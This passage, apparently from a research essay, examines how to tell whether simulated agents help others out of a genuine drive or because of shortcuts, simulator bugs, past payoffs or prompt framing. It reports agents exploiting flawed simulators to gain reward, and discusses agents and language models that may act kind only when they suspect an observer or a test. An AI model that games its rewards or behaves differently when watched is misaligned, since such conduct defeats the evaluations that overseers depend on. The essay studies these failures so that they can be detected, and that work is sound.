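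No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used an agent's internal representations to tell whether it tracks another agent's need or follows a shortcut. McGraw and colleagues left internal measurements for future work, and researchers who lesioned cooperating agents were testing which units mattered for coordination.

A researcher could first train a decoder to predict the partner's hunger from the activity of the agent's network. If the data came from the original training world, where hunger and the blue square always occurred together, the decoder might be perfectly accurate and still detect only the square. The data should therefore include hungry and fed partners both on and off the square.

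Even then, the network may contain information about hunger that the agent never uses. The researcher can check this by replacing the activity that represents a hungry partner with the activity recorded for a fed one, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the agent now keeps its food, and a similar change to the representation of the square has no effect, its behaviour probably depends on the partner's hunger. If only the change to the square stops the agent sharing, it is following the shortcut.

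## Which features of a simulator create or hide social behaviour?

A shortcut depends on a cue in the world, such as the blue square. An agent can also help, or fail to help, because of a simulator artifact, which is a detail in the program that runs the world, such as the rule that ends an episode or the order in which agents move. Designers rarely think of artifacts as payoffs, but artifacts can affect what an agent learns as much as food does.

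### When the episode ends

An agent gets no more reward once an episode ends. In *Gymnasium*, a paper on a widely used software library for building simulated worlds, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain that learning algorithms therefore value the time after a true ending at zero.

In all three worlds of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the episode ends for both agents if the partner starves. This was probably harmless in the food-sharing world, where Yoshida and Man reward only changes in need, so a fed agent that keeps eating loses nothing when the episode stops.

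The rule also matters little in Yoshida and Man's corridor. An agent that eats in time can keep its energy within about 0.05 of the set point, so its need, the square of that distance, is at most 0.0025. Yoshida and Man multiply changes in need by 100, so such an agent can gain at most 0.25 from the rest of the episode, whereas a meal eaten at an energy of −0.5 is worth 9.

The same rule could do real damage in a world that gives an agent 1 for every tick it stays alive. The following calculations are our own. With a discount factor of 0.99, unlimited survival is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the partner will starve in ten ticks and end the episode, the agent can expect only

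(1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 9.6

A selfish agent therefore gains about 90 by keeping its partner alive. If each meal postpones starvation by ten ticks, feeding the partner is worthwhile as long as the agent loses less than about 8.6 per meal.

Such a selfish agent would be hard to tell from a sympathetic one. Both would feed a hungry partner and ignore a fed one, and both would feed the wrong partners if a researcher scrambled their readings of their partners' hunger. Timing might distinguish them, though. The selfish agent does best to wait until the last safe tick, while an agent that loses reward for as long as its partner is hungry has a reason to feed it at once.

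Ending the episode when the partner dies can also hide a drive. Suppose each tick of the partner's hunger lowers a sympathetic agent's reward by 1, and the partner needs a meal every five ticks, each of which lowers the agent's reward by 3. After discounting, feeding the partner indefinitely lowers the agent's total reward by about 61, while letting it starve lowers it by only 9.6 because the penalty stops when the episode ends. The agent therefore lets its partner die, and a researcher might conclude that the drive was too weak.

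*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes both errors in agents that learn by imitating an expert. If the reward for resembling the expert is always positive, an agent can collect more of it by going round in circles than by finishing the task. If the reward is mostly negative, agents often end the episode early. The paper adds that agents with an always-positive reward often solve a task whatever they have learned about the expert, so good performance is weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

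Sanyal prevented this hidden incentive by letting the helper's episode continue after its partner died. The drive should also keep treating a dead partner as badly off, because otherwise the partner's death would still relieve the helper.

Researchers also stop episodes at a fixed tick to save computing time. Towers and colleagues use a race to distinguish this "truncation" from a true ending. A driver can cross the finish line on course for a crash if the race really ends there, but if the program merely stops at that point, the agent should learn to drive as if the race went on.

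*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that when a time limit cuts an episode short, the algorithm should estimate the rewards that would have followed. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice for the type of algorithm it uses. But *Learning to Locomote* (2020) warns that researchers often don't document how they handle time limits, although the choice affects the final policy. If a program treats a time limit as a true ending, a selfish agent that can see the clock may stop sharing near the end because repayment would come too late. The researcher could then miss that sharing is repaid for most of the episode.

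### Partners that share a network

In the open field, Yoshida and Man's two agents used the same network weights and learned from pooled experience, which makes learning easier. Any update that makes one agent more likely to share therefore does the same to its partner.

The training algorithm affects whether helping is rewarded. Suppose a gift lowers the giver's reward by 3 and raises the partner's by 4. If the algorithm evaluates each action by the giver's own reward, giving scores −3. If it scores whole policies by pairing two copies that take turns giving, each agent gains 1 once both have given. A researcher who trains ten pairs and keeps the one that survived longest also favours cooperation, even if the algorithm does not.

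Agents that are copies of one network may coordinate so well that they seem to understand each other, although they have only met copies of themselves. Giving each agent its own network and its own experience prevents this, and the agents can still learn complex behaviour. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams to play hide-and-seek. Agents with separate networks reached the same six stages of strategy as agents with a shared one, but needed more experience. Even with separate networks, the researcher should test each agent with a partner from a different training run.

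### Observations that reveal too much

An agent often observes its world as a list of numbers, and a programmer can easily include information the agent shouldn't have. If the list contains the partner's true hunger or last reward, the agent can bring food before the partner shows any sign of need, and may seem more perceptive than it is.

Leaked information can also spoil a control condition. The observations in Yoshida and Man's open field include a "movable flag", but their description does not make clear which agent it refers to. If it refers to the partner, agents that were not supposed to know their partner's condition could still tell when the partner was stranded. The uncoupled agents didn't help, so the main result would stand, but the comparison between agents with and without information about their partner would be less reliable.

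Before training any agent, a researcher can fit a small network to predict the partner's hidden state from the observations alone. If the network does better than chance when the observations should contain no clue to that state, they are leaking it. Information available only during training is less of a problem. In hide-and-seek, the network that estimated future reward had access to the whole world, while the network that chose actions had only the agent's own view and memory.

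Fixed starting positions can make observation almost unnecessary. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular test of teamwork, agents control allied units in a battle. *SMACv2* (2022) trained some policies that observed only which unit they controlled and how many time steps had passed. These policies did worse overall than policies with normal observations, but they did equally well in the easy scenarios and won a fair share of battles in some of the hard ones. Apparent teamwork may therefore be a memorised sequence of actions.

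A forager could do the same if its partner always started in the den and became hungry on tick 20. The new version of the StarCraft test varies the starting positions and team make-up, as *Imagine, Initialize, and Explore* (2024) describes. A researcher can also train a forager that observes only the clock. If it delivers as many meals as the supposedly sympathetic forager, the latter's deliveries are not evidence that it responds to its partner.

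### Who moves first

Many simulators treat agents as acting at the same time, but the program usually processes them one by one. In the game Clean Up, an agent cleans the river with a beam that stops at the first dirty tile. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) reports that a popular open-source version always fires the beams in the same order.

In one example, two agents clean on the same tick. The first clears the near tile, so the second agent's beam passes over it and clears the far one. If the researcher swaps the agents' labels without moving either agent, only the near tile becomes clean. This bug, which went unnoticed for years, could make an agent look more public-spirited in a count of cleaned tiles because of its label.

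The way a simulator resolves collisions can make agents appear social. If two foragers reach for the same berry and the program always gives it to agent 1, agent 2 may learn to stay back, and an observer could mistake this for politeness. *PettingZoo* (2020), which describes a library of multi-agent worlds, notes that overlooking one such tie is enough to create a bias that agents can learn.

The order of events also affects how well a team seems to work together. In Pursuit, eight agents try to surround moving targets, but the targets originally moved again before the program checked for captures. Terry and colleagues removed the effect of this last random move by swapping two lines of code. Average reward rose by 22% with one learning algorithm and 16% with another. Part of this rise may simply come from captures that previously didn't count.

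Terry and colleagues recommend having agents observe and act one after another, so that no agent acts on outdated information. The program can also randomise the order at each tick. To check for any remaining bias, the researcher can swap the labels of two identical agents and see whether the apparent generosity moves with the label.

### Respawning

Many programs replace a dead agent with a fresh one to keep the world populated. Suppose a sympathy drive gives an agent a reward of 5 whenever its partner's hunger ends, and giving the partner a meal reduces the agent's reward by 3. Feeding the partner then has a net value of 2. If the partner instead starves after ten ticks and reappears well fed, the program may treat this as the end of its hunger and give the agent the full 5. At a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth about 4.5, so the agent does better by letting its partner starve.

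Respawning can also hide a selfish reason for helping. An agent that needs a hunting partner has little reason to feed its current one if a replacement will soon appear anyway. The researcher can prevent both problems by making death permanent for the rest of the episode. If the simulation requires replacements, the drive should count each one as a new individual and give no reward for its arrival.

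Agents exploit deaths that carry little or no penalty. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe a program that played the video game Q*bert by luring an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for killing the enemy but did not count the player's death, so the program kept doing this.

### Rewards on a different scale

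Learning algorithms often work better if rewards have a standard size. Rescaling the drive and the agent's own payoff separately, though, changes the balance between them. If the agent's own payoff has a standard deviation of 4 and its partner's benefit has one of 0.5, dividing each by its own standard deviation turns a drive weight of 0.5 into

0.5 × 4/0.5 = 4

If the program keeps updating these figures, the effective weight can also change during training. As the agent learns to keep its partner fed, the partner's condition varies less and the drive becomes stronger, even though w stays the same.

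Another common method is clipping, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1. A gift with a net value of 2 then counts the same as a snack worth 1, so a sympathetic agent may have no reason to choose the gift.

Subtracting the average reward doesn't change the agent's choices if all episodes last equally long. But if a partner's death ends the episode, subtracting 1 from a survival reward of 1 removes the agent's selfish reason to keep the partner alive, and subtracting more gives the agent a reason to end the episode.

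Researchers can avoid these problems by scaling both parts of the reward by the same constant, which they fix before training and also use for the selfish baseline. They should also record the rewards the algorithm actually receives, because these may differ from the published formula.

### A button for helping

When helping takes a single action, an agent will sometimes help by accident. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, an agent that always eats loses its partner within about 20 ticks on average. By our calculation, an agent that chooses at random between eating and passing food would usually keep both alive for the full 2,000 ticks, because neither is likely to go without food long enough to starve.

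The random agent passes food to a fed partner as often as to a hungry one, but it would look very caring to a researcher who judged agents only by how long the pair survived. So the researcher should again check when the agent gives food.

Sanyal warns that an action set that directly favours helping can make apparent kindness trivial. His corridor is a better test in this respect, since the agent has to fetch the food and carry it before passing it. A designer can go further by replacing "pass" with an ordinary "drop" action that works anywhere. A decoy button that takes the same effort to press but benefits nobody would show how often agents press buttons for no social reason.

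### Exploits on record

Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs by copying the successful ones with random changes. They chose 32 stories because they were surprising, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often it happens.

In one of the stories about social behaviour, robots that competed for food turned on a blue light when they found some, then hid the light from their rivals by driving behind the food. Other robots lit up beside poison after their competitors had learned to treat blue as a sign of food. Selection favoured robots that kept food from their rivals, so these robots were not exploiting a bug.

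The closest case to a false sign of kindness comes from digital organisms that could release a substance that benefited their neighbours. Researchers kept the penalty for releasing it low until the organisms had evolved to do so, then raised the penalty. Most populations soon stopped, but some kept releasing it even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times. In many of these, the genes for helping overlapped with genes essential for metabolism, so a mutation could rarely remove one without damaging the other. The helping persisted because of how the program stored genes. A neural network might similarly keep giving food away if the same weights control how it carries food for itself.

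In Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, some organisms shared code with their neighbours and others stole processor time from them. Tierra's designer had not planned these relationships. They arose because the system let one organism run another's code, so although they are social, they are not evidence for or against a drive to help.

Other stories show only that agents exploit simulators. Virtual creatures that were supposed to learn to walk grew tall and fell over, which gave them a high average speed. Swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the physics calculation pushed them forward. A program that played a version of tic-tac-toe had opponents, but it won through a flaw in their software. It chose a square so far away that they ran out of memory and crashed.

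Baker, who later trained agents with random social preferences, led the hide-and-seek experiments. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and seekers learned to climb in with ramps. When the hiders locked the ramps in place away from the shelter, the seekers used one to climb onto a box and rode the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Some hiders also ran out of the play area behind boxes. Riding boxes and leaving the play area are exploits of the simulator and are not evidence about social motives.

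The hiders' teamwork is social, but Baker and colleagues gave every hider the team's reward, which is enough to explain the division of labour. While preparing against box-riding seekers, teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider did. All these cases date from 2019 or earlier, but the same problem can arise with any agent that learns from reward in a flawed simulator.

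### An audit

A researcher can check for simulator artifacts in the following order, starting with the easiest tests. If a test reveals a problem, it makes sense to fix the program before running the next one.

1. **Selfish baseline.** Train the baseline with the same reward scale as the sympathetic agents. If it helps, look for a payoff in the episode rule, shared weights or respawning before crediting any drive.
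2. **Random agent.** Let an agent choose its actions at random and record how often it helps and how long its partner survives. A trained agent should do better than this, and it should direct its help to partners in need.
3. **Partner replaced by an object.** Put a battery in the partner's place that runs down at the same rate and accepts food. Disconnect the drive and train new agents. If they still charge the battery, the program is rewarding them for keeping a number high. Then connect the drive to the battery. A simple coupling will probably make agents charge it too, in which case the drive responds to a number and not to a fellow agent.
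4. **Changed episode rule.** Train new agents in a version where a partner's death neither ends the helper's episode nor changes its other payoffs. Agents trained under the old rule might keep helping out of habit. If helping disappears, the ending was probably supporting it. If helping appears for the first time, the old ending may have given sympathetic agents an easy escape.
5. **Second simulator.** Ask someone to rebuild the world from its written rules, without using the original code, and repeat the main comparison. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved electronic circuit that relied on peculiarities of one particular chip, and got worse when the researcher disconnected parts that should have had no effect. A social result could depend just as closely on one program. If the sympathetic agents help and the selfish ones don't in both versions, a bug in either program is a much less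 likely explanation, although both may still share a mistake in the written rules.

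## What if the agents already know that kindness is wanted?

An agent may act kindly because it expects an observer to reward it later, or because it learned to do so before it entered the simulation. An audit of the simulator will reveal neither reason. An agent that lacks the drive being tested can therefore still help others after a researcher removes every payoff for helping from the environment.

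### A world without a judge

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes testing altruism in sealed simulated worlds he calls simboxes ("simulation sandboxes"). Agents would be born, grow up and die there, usually in a fantasy setting with magic instead of technology. They would start out selfish, seeking to increase their own control over the future, and gradually come to serve the values of others. Human judges would rate how the agents treat each other, but the agents would never see the ratings and so could not learn from them.

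In the final test, an agent that has won power over its whole world must either give up its life to resurrect and permanently empower all the other agents, or keep its power forever at their expense.

Cannell points out that this test fails if the agent believes that life is a trial with a reward in an afterlife. Such an agent has reason to behave well in order to earn that reward. A selfish agent that expects paradise could give up its life as readily as an altruistic one.

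In the helping inequality, this belief adds to the return R. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a judge will give it a reward of 50, twenty ticks from now, for helping. With a discount factor of 0.99, that prospect is worth

0.1 × 0.99²⁰ × 50 = 4.1

If a selfish agent knows that kindness is wanted, it will give up 3 units of payoff to help a lame partner or a stranger it will never meet again. Making the choice private won't reveal its selfishness if it thinks the judge sees everything.

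The judges could inspect the agent's mind, but Cannell expects this to take too many resources to do for every important decision. He would rather prevent agents from coming to believe in moral judgement after death. He considers this harder than preventing them from discovering the simulation, because so many human cultures have developed that belief. Confucianism and some Greek philosophy give him hope that a culture can do without it.

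Failing that, he would have the agents believe in a judge who rewards something unrelated to altruism. His historical example is the Aztec paradise for people killed by lightning, drowning or certain diseases.

A selfish baseline would still be useful, as long as both kinds of agent hold the same belief and don't expect a reward large enough to make both help every time.

### Could the agents work it out?

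Cannell thinks that agents raised in a low-tech world would have almost no chance of discovering the simulation, since they would lack even the concept of a computer. He says a genius born in a village in 400 BCE might at best have become a Plato. He allows that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outside world from very little evidence. But he expects this to take about as much computation as a whole civilisation uses, which the people running the simulation would almost certainly notice.

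This answers the worry about escape fairly well, but the worry about motive less well. An agent doesn't need to know about computers to suspect that somebody powerful is watching and favours the good. People reach this idea easily, according to Cannell's own account of religious history.

The experimenters may also give the agents evidence of a watcher. Cannell suggests that human visitors might guide the first agents, and a mysterious teacher who comes and goes is a good reason to believe in one. The simplest world he proposes is a text adventure in which a language model describes what happens. Many stories reward good deeds, so the model might too, which would create a return path that nobody wrote into the rules.

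The judges' ratings could also have an influence because researchers would use them to decide which designs to develop further, though individual agents never receive them. A design whose agents readily believe that a judge exists could score as well as one whose agents care about others, so repeated selection might favour either.

### Agents that have read about the game

Cannell advises against testing an agent that "has digested much of our internet", because its awareness of simulations could spoil the test. Many recent social simulations use such agents, built on large language models. These models learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing and then usually receive further training to be helpful. That writing includes discussions of cooperation games and of what people think of those who cheat in them.

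Language models' behaviour in games like the prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on how the game is presented. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the models as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, citing experiments with models that are now old. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, and on average they chose selfishly about 91% of the time. When the dilemmas were presented as realistic stories, adding numerical payoffs made 14 models choose what game theory predicts for selfish players 7.7 percentage points more often, and the option with the best total outcome 10.6 points less often.

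The story itself can have a much larger effect. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which models played four games, presented either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. The payoffs were the same in both versions. GPT-4 cooperated at these rates:

| Game | Business meeting | Friends |
|---|---|---|
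| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 98.7% |
| Snowdrift | 0% | 99% |
| Stag hunt | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| Prisoner's delight | 100% | 100% |

In the prisoner's delight, cooperating is the best choice even for a selfish player. GPT-4 responded strongly to the payoffs when games were framed as business, but it cooperated almost regardless of them when the players were framed as friends. A researcher who ran only the friendly version could easily mistake this cooperation for a sign that GPT-4 cared about the other player.

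The figures are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read them off published charts. GPT-4 is also an old model. The story may also contain real information. A friend is likely to return a favour, so the word "friend" can suggest a return that the payoff table leaves out. People also cooperate at different rates in the same game depending on whether its name suggests a community or a market.

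An effect of layout alone is harder to defend. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents to be strategic and maximise their own payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They gave this instruction as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. When gpt-5.2 agents played each other, those given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less than those given the prose. The gap was about 77 points for claude-haiku-4-5, 36 for gemini-2.5-flash and 1 for deepseek-v3.2.

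Against a partner that always cooperated, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the prose. Cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5, so 2 is the largest gap possible. By our calculation, the prose agents must have cooperated in practically every round and the table agents in practically none. Nobody had told either group that the partner would never defect, so fear of retaliation can't explain the difference unless the layout itself made one group more cautious.

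Changing how the agents saw the history of the game had a smaller effect, usually moving cooperation by less than 10 points. Moral language in the instructions raised cooperation.

### Changing one thing in a prompt

In a programmed world, a researcher can lower the payoff from helping without changing anything else. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show why this is difficult with a prompt. They asked a language model to act as a shopper and varied the price of 40 products from zero to twice the usual price. They also asked it to fill in details the prompt left out. When a product's price was higher, the model gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase of it, a higher price for the competing product and a longer shelf life.

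These assumptions are reasonable, because in ordinary life a high price often goes with high prices elsewhere, but they spoil the experiment. When Gui and Toubia asked 991 people the same question, fewer were willing to buy as the price rose. The model's simulated shoppers were most willing to buy at mid-range prices.

The same problem would affect a test of kindness. Suppose helping a neighbour takes one hour in one prompt and five in another. The model may assume that a neighbour who asks for five hours is a closer friend or in worse trouble. The partner's benefit b, or the return R, then rises along with the cost c. If the agent keeps helping, the researcher can't tell whether it has a strong drive or has assumed a higher b or R.

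To check for this, a researcher could ask the model, in separate prompts, how badly the neighbour needs help and how likely they are to repay it. If the answers change with the cost of helping, then changing the cost also changes what the model assumes about the neighbour. The prompt could state the need and the chance of repayment to hold them fixed, but that would also draw attention to them. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing drink, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less and refused if it cost more.

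Their preferred solution is to tell the model about the experiment. The prompt explains that the price is random and asks the model to predict what a customer who doesn't know this will do. This reduced the error in every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between predicted and actual buying rates fell from 0.532 to 0.397.

This is sensible for forecasting human behaviour but much less suitable for testing the model's own motives. A model that knows the design also knows that the researcher is measuring its kindness, and Cannell wants to keep that knowledge from his agents.

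### Disguising the game

Researchers can instead remove the words that suggest what they want. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), the agents choose between "Option A" (defection) and "Option B" (cooperation), and the prompt contains no moral language. The study also multiplies all the payoffs by the same number, which leaves the best choice unchanged. For example, payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0 become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

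*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) extends this check to ten scales, five languages and five models. According to the paper, a cooperation rate from a single payoff table may be either a stable trait of the model or an artefact of the scale and framing. But an agent with a stable motive can still be somewhat sensitive to scale, because larger rewards make an imperfect agent's choices less random.

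Even with neutral labels, a model may still recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its training by the order of the four payoffs. If cooperation disappears under the new labels, the old wording probably caused it. If cooperation persists, the model may give weight to its partner's payoff, or it may have recognised the game.

### Morality by instruction

In *Why Are We Moral?*, accepted for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Ziheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) placed language-model agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society and gave them their motives in words. The agents lose health over time and regain it by gathering plants or hunting, which is safer and more successful in groups. They can also talk, give health to each other, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parent's disposition.

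Each run starts with eight agents, two for each of four dispositions. Selfish agents care only about surviving and reproducing, and do nothing for their children. Kin-focused agents care about their family. Reciprocal agents also care about others who show the same concern, and universal agents care about everyone. The table shows how many runs still had living agents of each type after 80 steps.

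| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Dispositions hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ziheng and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selfishness does badly. They also argue that universal agents do best when others are hard to judge, since nobody mistakes their behaviour for hostility. The results with hidden dispositions fit this, but they come from only four runs. In the discussion, they claim that universal agents led when there was less time to talk, but in the table, reciprocal agents survived in more runs.

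A second language model identified agents' dispositions from their actions with 89% accuracy, and rewording the prompts lowered this by no more than three percentage points. This suggests that the agents acted in character, but it does not test whether the same types would survive after the rewording. In the standard setting, two other models gave similar results, with kin-focused agents again coming out ahead most often.

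The program requires each agent to act in character by checking, before each action, that its plan fits its assigned disposition. Ziheng and colleagues state that individual agents are following instructions, and that the emergent result is which type comes to dominate the population.

The study can therefore show how agents with given motives fare together in a particular world. In the standard setting, for example, kin-focused agents benefited from the help of universal agents and used the surplus for their own families. Such results help in judging whether kind agents would survive among less kind ones.

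Prompted behaviour reveals little about an innate drive, because a drive shapes what an agent learns, whereas a prompt assigns a character to a model that is already trained. The universal agent shares its food and the selfish agent robs its neighbours, both because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions. A prompt also has no drive weight to set, so telling an agent to care "half as much" about its partner doesn't guarantee that it will give up half as much.

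A neutral disposition, which the study doesn't include, would show how much the model helps without being told to. A researcher could also instruct some agents to care about something arbitrary, such as whether their partner owns blue stones. If these agents sacrifice as much health for blue stones as universal agents do for hungry neighbours, the universal agents' sacrifices are evidence of obedience rather than special concern for need.

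### Recognising a test

AI developers have reported that their language models sometimes output text during safety tests saying that the situation looks like a test. Such text doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour, and a model may also have detected the test without such output. To find out whether suspecting a test affects behaviour, a researcher can vary how obvious the signs of a test are while keeping the payoffs fixed. If the model is kinder when the signs are obvious, some of its kindness is probably a response to signs of being tested.

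This concern hardly applies to small agents trained from scratch. A forager that starts with random network weights has never read about experiments, and it learns what to expect only from the rewards it has received. A judge who has never rewarded it can't affect its choices. Yoshida and Man's agents knew only their own simulated environments, so test recognition is no reason to doubt those results.

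A small agent can still learn to perform for an observer if the observer rewards it during training. Suppose a lamp is lit in half of the training episodes, and the program adds a bonus for every meal shared in those episodes. A selfish forager should learn to share when the lamp is lit and keep its food when it is dark. A forager whose sympathetic drive outweighs the loss of a meal should share in both cases. If a researcher trained and tested foragers only with the lamp lit, the two would look the same.

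## Must payoffs be removed from the world in which agents learn?

A selfish forager can learn to share if it gets a bonus for sharing under a lit lamp, and what it learned may still affect its behaviour after the bonus ends. Training agents only in worlds where helping brings no return would guard against this, but such worlds may be an unnatural place to test a copy of human social motives, which people develop in families and groups where cooperation is often rewarded. An agent that never gains anything from a partner may also never learn the skills it needs to help.

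### Instincts and upbringing

If the return R is zero throughout training, a selfish agent has no reason to learn to help, so it should bring no habit of helping into the test. An agent with a social drive can still learn useful skills in such a world. In the corridor environment of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, agents with a coupling learned to fetch food, carry it and hand it over, although their stranded partner could do nothing for them.

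Byrnes's views on upbringing are relevant to this question, although he is writing about future AGI, not small test worlds. He argues that a kind upbringing is not enough, noting that people have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving human homes, sometimes with gruesome results. He proposes combining the right innate social instincts with the right life experience.

Byrnes also doubts that upbringing has a lasting effect on a mind that never stops learning. Parents often succeed in influencing a child's behaviour at home, but the grown child may move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. As a first approximation, he would therefore ignore an AGI's childhood and look at its reward function and the real world where it ends up. But he grants that people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and that an AGI might take irreversible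 actions or rewrite itself before later experience corrects what it learned early.

If his first approximation is right, payoffs in training do little to distort a test in the long run, as long as the agent keeps learning after the payoffs stop. The risk of distortion is greater if the researcher freezes the policy.

### Worlds where cooperation pays

Softmax, a company that trains groups of agents in simple game-like worlds, puts far more weight on the environment. Its *Align to flourish* describes "organic alignment", in which individuals that depend on each other come to share the goal of their group's flourishing, much as liver and muscle cells serve one body. The company wants to start with small groups of agents, treat each successful group as a larger agent, and repeat this until such systems can align with people in the same way.

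In *Red Button, Blue Button*, written for the company, Agarwal (2026) draws an analogy with programming. Language models learned some programming by reading code, but became much more reliable when they also trained on tasks where a computer could run the code and check it. Agarwal argues that agents that have to bargain, delegate, build reputations and repair trust "probably need training environments where those things are real".

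Agarwal's main example is an online poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. Those who press red always survive, and those who press blue survive only if most people press blue. Language models that answered quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned at length more often chose red. Agarwal suspects that the quick answer is a "cached social policy" picked up from human writing, but warns that small changes in wording also change the answers.

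All these skills are as useful to a selfish agent as to a sympathetic one, and dependence on others raises the return R for both. Softmax hopes agents will also acquire a truly shared goal, which should still matter to an agent when the group is no longer useful to it. Neither piece reports an experiment in which agents acquired such a goal.

Payoffs do not even guarantee cooperation. In *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment*, Nguyen (2025) trained agents in grid worlds with a different kind of berry in each quarter. The agents settled on collecting selfishly, although reciprocity could have brought the group more.

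Agarwal acknowledges that cooperation has a mixed record in nature and society, with failures such as cancer, slavery and factory farming, and that groups of AI agents might get better at hiding their motives. A reader commenting on *alignment first intelligence later* also worries that AIs aligned with their group might come to see humans as parasites on it.

### Training with payoffs and testing without them

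A compromise is to train agents in a mixed world, where helping sometimes benefits the helper, and test them in one where it never does. The agents get practice at watching a partner and carrying food to it, and the test removes the selfish reason to do so.

The agents must be able to tell when helping benefits them. Otherwise they learn only the average return from helping, and a selfish agent may go on sharing in the test. Training with both visibly lame partners, which never return help, and healthy ones, which do, would give a selfish agent a chance to learn the difference.

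Even then, an agent may help in the test only because a reward taught it to in training. Letting it keep learning during the test may solve this problem if its reward comes only from the world or from the drive its designer gave it. A selfish agent that gets nothing back for its gifts should then eventually stop giving.

### A caregiver who leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studied how a learner might keep a caregiver's values once the caregiver has gone. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward lowers its reward by 0.045. At first, a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the square. If nothing is in the way, the longest walk takes eight steps and lowers its reward by 0.36, so the agent gains by going. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes, after which walking to the square only lowers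 the agent's reward.

An ordinary learning agent soon stopped going to the square. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent an internal social reward model, a neural network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. This agent's total reward is

U = Re + P·Rs + (1 − P)·Ri

where Re is the reward from the world itself (here, only the cost of moving), Rs is the caregiver's reward, and Ri is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. Once alone, the agent receives roughly what the caregiver would have given it. Over ten training runs, it reached the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

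The prediction could also guide new learning. Some agents spent their time with the caregiver in grids with one obstacle and then trained alone in grids with five. They did better than agents whose policies were frozen when the caregiver left, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards.

In a second task, a boulder blocks another agent's path to its goal. The learner can pick up the boulder and put it elsewhere, and the caregiver rewards the learner when the other agent reaches the goal. The other agent follows a fixed rule and never helps the learner in return. After the caregiver left, ordinary learners stopped helping, but learners with the reward model kept clearing the path in new grids.

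Persistence without reward does not prove that a drive is innate. These agents learned to value another agent's success through the caregiver's reward, which is an environment payoff, and their reward function contains no term for that success. After the caregiver leaves, they still give up a little reward to help a partner that does nothing for them, even though they are still learning. A researcher who saw only this later behavior could easily credit them with an innate concern for others.

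Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built their agent to value the caregiver's feedback from the start and gave it a ready-made way to predict that feedback. Byrnes similarly thinks the wish for approval is innate in people. He might disagree about how long the learned value would last, since he expects the brain to drop desires that stop predicting reward. In the simulation, the reward model learns only while the caregiver is present. If every rescue without praise counted as evidence that rescues are worth nothing, the agent would presumably stop helping.

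The method also depends on how well the agent learned the caregiver's values. Doubling the number of rewards the agent had seen cut the prediction error roughly tenfold. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the usual data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often and sometimes moved in loops.

What the caregiver rewards matters too. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a simple learner praised for moving the boulder would take moving boulders as its goal. A researcher could check for this by putting the boulder where it blocks nobody.

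### Four groups

To separate the effect of a drive from that of past payoffs, a researcher can train four groups of agents, two with the drive and two without it. One group with the drive and one without it train in a world where helping brings a payoff. All four groups then take the same test, in which helping brings no payoff. The helping rates in this table are invented.

| | Helping did not pay in training | Helping paid in training |
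|---|---|---|
| No drive | 5% | 35% |
| Drive | 40% | 90% |

Among agents trained without payoffs, the drive raises helping by 35 percentage points, from 5% to 40%. Among those trained with payoffs, it raises helping by 55 points, from 35% to 90%, for an average effect of 45 points. Past payoffs add 30 points without the drive and 50 with it, for an average of 40. A researcher who compared only the agents that had both with the agents that had neither would find a difference of 85 points and might attribute all of it to the drive.

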